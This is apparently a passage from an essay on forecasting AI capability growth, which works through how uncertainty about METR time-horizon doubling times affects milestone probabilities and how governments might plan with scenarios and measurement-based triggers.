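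Alexander was also somewhat unfair to Cowen. He quoted the passages about unpredictability and the conclusion, but not Cowen's explanation of why we can't stand still or his support for alignment research. *Open Thread 270*, a later post on Alexander's blog, records that both men replied again, partly about whether Alexander had misunderstood Cowen. The fallacy is real, but it describes Cowen's whole argument less well than it describes people who dismiss AI because nobody can predict it.

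Leopold Aschenbrenner objected in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* that Cowen had also called recent AI progress unpredictable and had been wrong. He wrote that the people who predicted it correctly were the same people who now worried about controlling AI. Their success is some evidence that we can predict how fast AI improves, although when many people make forecasts, some will be right by luck. It is weaker evidence that they can predict what AI will do to the world.

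### What wider error bars do to a forecast

We can see the effect of uncertainty by calculating how long the best 50% time horizon will take to grow from 16 hours to 167 hours, a working month. This takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

Suppose we aren't sure of the doubling time, d. We think it is as likely to be above four months as below, and as likely to be under two months as over eight. A simple way to express this is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of d follows a bell curve centred on ln 4. The curve's standard deviation, σ, measures how unsure we are.

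The horizon reaches 167 hours within t months if 3.4 doublings take no longer than t. The chance of this is

P = Φ(ln(t / 13.5) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre. For two years, ln(24/13.5) is 0.57. If σ is 0.5, that is about 1.15 standard deviations, and P is 87%. The table gives the results for more and less certain forecasters, along with the range in which each thinks d lies with a chance of about two in three.

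| σ | Likely range for d | Within six months | Within two years | After more than five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 to 6.6 months | 5% | 87% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 11 months | 21% | 72% | 7% |
| 2 | 16 days to 30 months | 34% | 61% | 23% |

As uncertainty grows, the chance of reaching a one-month horizon within two years falls from 87% to 61%, as a doubter would expect. But the chance of reaching it within six months rises from 5% to 34%. The median stays at 13.5 months because uncertainty spreads the possible dates in both directions.

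The average wait can rise even as early arrival becomes more likely. It is about 15 months when σ is 0.5 and 100 months when σ is 2, because a few extremely slow cases pull it up. Someone who reported only the average would say that the added uncertainty had delayed the milestone by seven years, even though it made reaching the milestone within six months more than six times as likely.

A critic could widen the range only on the slow side, but would then need a reason to expect slower growth, such as a coming shortage of chips, and not knowing the rate isn't such a reason. If we use a σ of 0.5 for doubling times below four months and 2 for those above, the chance within six months stays at 5% and the chance within two years falls to 61%.

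The calculation also assumes that growth continues at some rate. If we give a 20% chance to growth stopping before the horizon reaches 167 hours, we have to multiply every chance of arrival by 0.8. With σ at 1, that leaves a 17% chance of arrival within six months and 57% within two years, which is still good reason to prepare.

Greater uncertainty about timing strengthens the case for some preparations and weakens it for others. A safeguard that takes six months to set up becomes more urgent, because the milestone is more likely to arrive before the safeguard is ready. But an expensive programme that pays off only if the milestone arrives within two years becomes a worse investment, because the chance of wasting the money triples from 13% to 39%.

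### The case against using probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would object to some uses of such numbers. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) criticizes governments that rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A government that restricts people's freedom should be able to justify the restriction to them, and it can't do so with a number that nobody can explain.

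Narayanan and Kapoor find neither similar cases nor a reliable theory for estimating the risk of human extinction caused by AI, which leaves only personal judgement. Insurers, by contrast, can justify their estimates with records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics.

Those judgements vary widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them said 12% or more. The median for experienced forecasters was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero.

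Narayanan and Kapoor explain why we can't judge forecasts of very rare events by the forecaster's record, as we normally would. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and each difference barely affects their scores under the usual scoring rules. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster was better under one common rule, and about a trillion under another. A good record at predicting elections therefore can't show that someone's estimate of a tiny risk is right.

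They also suspect that most estimates are too high. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. One scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of their range.

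But choosing a high number isn't always biased. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The middle value is 0.1%, but the average is 3.4%. If many planets were in the same position, about 3.4% would suffer the disaster, so a cost-benefit calculation should use the average. This doesn't justify an estimate with no evidence behind it, because the three values would also be guesses.

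Most of these objections don't apply to forecasts of the time horizon. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because forecasters can build a track record on them. A prediction that the horizon will pass 167 hours within two years can be checked in two years, if METR or someone else has long enough tasks by then.

Their warning about definitions applies much more directly. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy. A reliable forecast of a one-month time horizon could also mean little for policy if success on METR's tasks doesn't carry over to ordinary jobs.

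Narayanan and Kapoor also draw a conclusion that their scepticism doesn't support. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and say such restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. When a reader asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk, they left the argument for a later essay. They do argue that the burden of evidence lies on people who want to restrict others' freedom. This is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it doesn't help us estimate how large the danger is.

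### Ranges of probability

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where we can measure the probabilities, as in roulette, from "uncertainty", where we can't. Economists now call the second kind Knightian uncertainty. Someone who says that nobody knows how fast AI will progress may mean that the rate of progress is uncertain in this sense.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which many people treat risk and uncertainty differently. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow." No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first suggests they think black has less than a one-in-three chance and the second suggests they think it has more.

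Some philosophers and statisticians therefore allow imprecise probabilities, which are ranges rather than single numbers. The range for black is zero to two-thirds. Someone who can't choose a σ for the doubling time might say that the chance of a one-month horizon within six months is between 5% and 34%. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this view in a footnote, where they say a forecaster's true belief about extinction tends to be a wide range.

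A range doesn't always lead to a decision. Take the earlier example of $10 million of preparations that would prevent $100 million of damage, but suppose the damage comes if the horizon reaches a month within six months. The estimated probability of that ranges from 5% to 34%, and the spending is worthwhile only if the probability is above 10%. One cautious rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Without the preparations, the expected loss could be as high as $34 million, but with them it is $10 million, so under this rule we should prepare.

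This rule doesn't always favour people who fear AI. Suppose the preparations would also delay a useful medicine, at an expected cost that could be anything up to $40 million. The worst case with preparations is then $50 million, and by the same rule we should do nothing. If a restriction's harms are as uncertain as its benefits, we can't decide whether to adopt it by caution alone.

Taken literally, "nobody knows" would mean that the probability of fast progress could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and evidence can't narrow that range. Suppose new evidence is ten times as likely if progress will be fast as if it won't. A range from 10% to 50% would become 53% to 91%. But no evidence can change a probability of 0% or 100%, so someone who started with the full range would learn nothing even if the time horizon doubled every month for a year. Hardly anyone thinks this way, so people who say that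 nobody knows usually have a narrower range in mind, and it's fair to ask what it is.

### Confident of danger, but not of the date

Some of the people most worried about AI also reject extrapolation. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI far smarter than people would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. A page of the book's online supplement, *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, answers that we can't.

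The supplement accepts that a line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two. But nobody knows how far the line must go before something important happens. For example, we can extend the trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, but we can't tell in advance which level of perplexity will come with a given skill at chess, let alone with the ability to kill everyone. Developers have to run the AI to find out what it can do.

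Uncertainty about which level of capability is dangerous can matter more than uncertainty about the growth rate. If the time horizon doubles every 2.4 to 6.6 months, it will take 8 to 22 months to grow from 16 hours to 167. If we instead knew that it doubles every four months, but not whether the dangerous level is 40 hours or 20,000, the danger could arrive in anything from 5 to 41 months.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to say when somebody will use 10^27 arithmetic operations to train an AI, but easy to say how it would end if somebody built an AI much smarter than people. These views are consistent, since a doctor can know that a disease is fatal without knowing when the patient will die. But the doctor has seen other patients with the disease, and nobody has seen an AI far smarter than people. So even if we accept their criticism of extrapolation, we still need separate evidence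 for their claim about the danger.

The same criticism also weakens reassuring forecasts. If nobody knows which time horizon is dangerous, nobody knows that a horizon of a week or a month is safe.

### Combining the trend with doubts about it

A forecaster who is unsure whether the trend will continue can divide the probability between several cases. Alexander gave a simple example in a discussion with readers of his blog. Suppose the trend would bring AGI within five to ten years, and progress is equally likely to be slower than the trend, about on trend or faster. The chance of AGI in that time is then about two-thirds. He saw no reason to put most of the probability on progress far slower than the trend.

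This is a fair challenge to a confident doubter, but the two-thirds figure depends on how we divide the possibilities. If growth is equally likely to stop, slow down, continue or speed up, the chance is only one half. Alexander had objected to this kind of counting when he discussed the starship. Readers replied that present methods might never lead to AGI, or that AI companies might run out of money. The forecast therefore needs more support than the equal weights provide.

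Weights are more useful when the forecaster defines each case precisely and gives reasons for the weights. In the slower case, for example, the median doubling time might be 12 months, roughly what we would expect if growth in computing power halved. The median could be four months on trend and two months in the faster case, with a σ of 0.5 in all three cases. The chance that the horizon goes from 16 to 167 hours within two years is then 15% in the slower case, 87% on trend and 99% in the faster case. The table combines these probabilities.

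| Weight on slower, on-trend and faster | Within six months | Within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 15% | 67% |
| 50%, 35%, 15% | 8% | 53% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 13% | 72% |

Two forecasters who disagree can see whether they differ about the weights or about what happens in each case. They can also agree in advance how new results should change the weights. For example, if they start with equal weights and a result is three times as likely in the slower case as on trend, and practically impossible in the faster case, the weights become 75% for the slower case, 25% for the trend and about zero for the faster case.

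The weights still come from judgement. We can rely on it less by basing the width of the forecast on errors in hindcasts, using the formula that fitted past technologies. If we estimate a four-month doubling time from two yearly changes, the forecast for two years from now is 1,024 hours, with a typical error of a factor of about 24 and a 71% chance of passing 167 hours. METR's long-run trend, estimated from six yearly changes, gives a forecast of 210 hours, with a typical error of a factor of five and a 56% chance of passing 167 hours.

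The 71% nearly matches the lognormal result with σ = 1, so a σ of 1 reflects about the right amount of uncertainty for such a short trend if AI is as predictable as other technologies, though we don't know that it is.

Planners can also work with scenarios before anyone agrees on how likely each one is. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large international group of experts, treats a slowdown, progress at current rates and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible up to 2030. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose such scenarios. They point out that governments plan for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, and suggest planning for rapid AI progress in the same way.

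Planning for several plausible scenarios avoids a long argument about whether the chance of one is 20% or 40%. But officials need a rough idea of the probabilities to decide which scenarios are plausible, and a better one to divide a limited budget between them. They also need to know what difference they can make. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how fast AI would progress under different policies, because a 20% chance of an event doesn't show whether a policy would raise or lower that chance.

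Some policies make sense in every scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader who questioned their certainty agreed, but asked whether these policies should also have to help if the risk were high. A policy that passes both tests would be easy to support. The difficulty is with expensive measures that make sense only if the danger is great, because they fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test even if the danger is real.

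### Plans that depend on measurements

Governments can also decide in advance which results would make them act. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Officials who can't agree on when this will happen may still agree on what to do if it does. Retraining programmes can wait for observed job losses, but safety measures have to respond to what AI systems can do.

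A trigger makes a forecast less important but doesn't remove the need for one, because preparations take time. Suppose a government wants to be ready when the time horizon reaches 2,000 hours, or a working year. Its preparations take 12 months, and it gets test results two months late. It must choose a trigger that AI systems will reach at least 14 months before they reach 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 14 months | Latest safe trigger |
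|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1 | 1,000 hours |
| 7 months | 2 | 500 hours |
| 4 months | 3.5 | 177 hours |
| 2 months | 7 | 16 hours |

Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. A government that wants to be ready even if the horizon doubles every two months should therefore have started preparing already. If the doubling time turns out to be seven months, it will be ready almost three years early. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the preparations cost to maintain and how bad it would be to finish too late.

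A government also has to act earlier if its measurements are slow or unreliable. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI develops quickly. If results arrive a year late rather than two months late, a government that assumes a four-month doubling time has to set its trigger at 31 hours instead of 177. METR's tasks from early 2026 couldn't measure either level reliably, so this plan also requires someone to pay for longer tests before AI systems reach the trigger.
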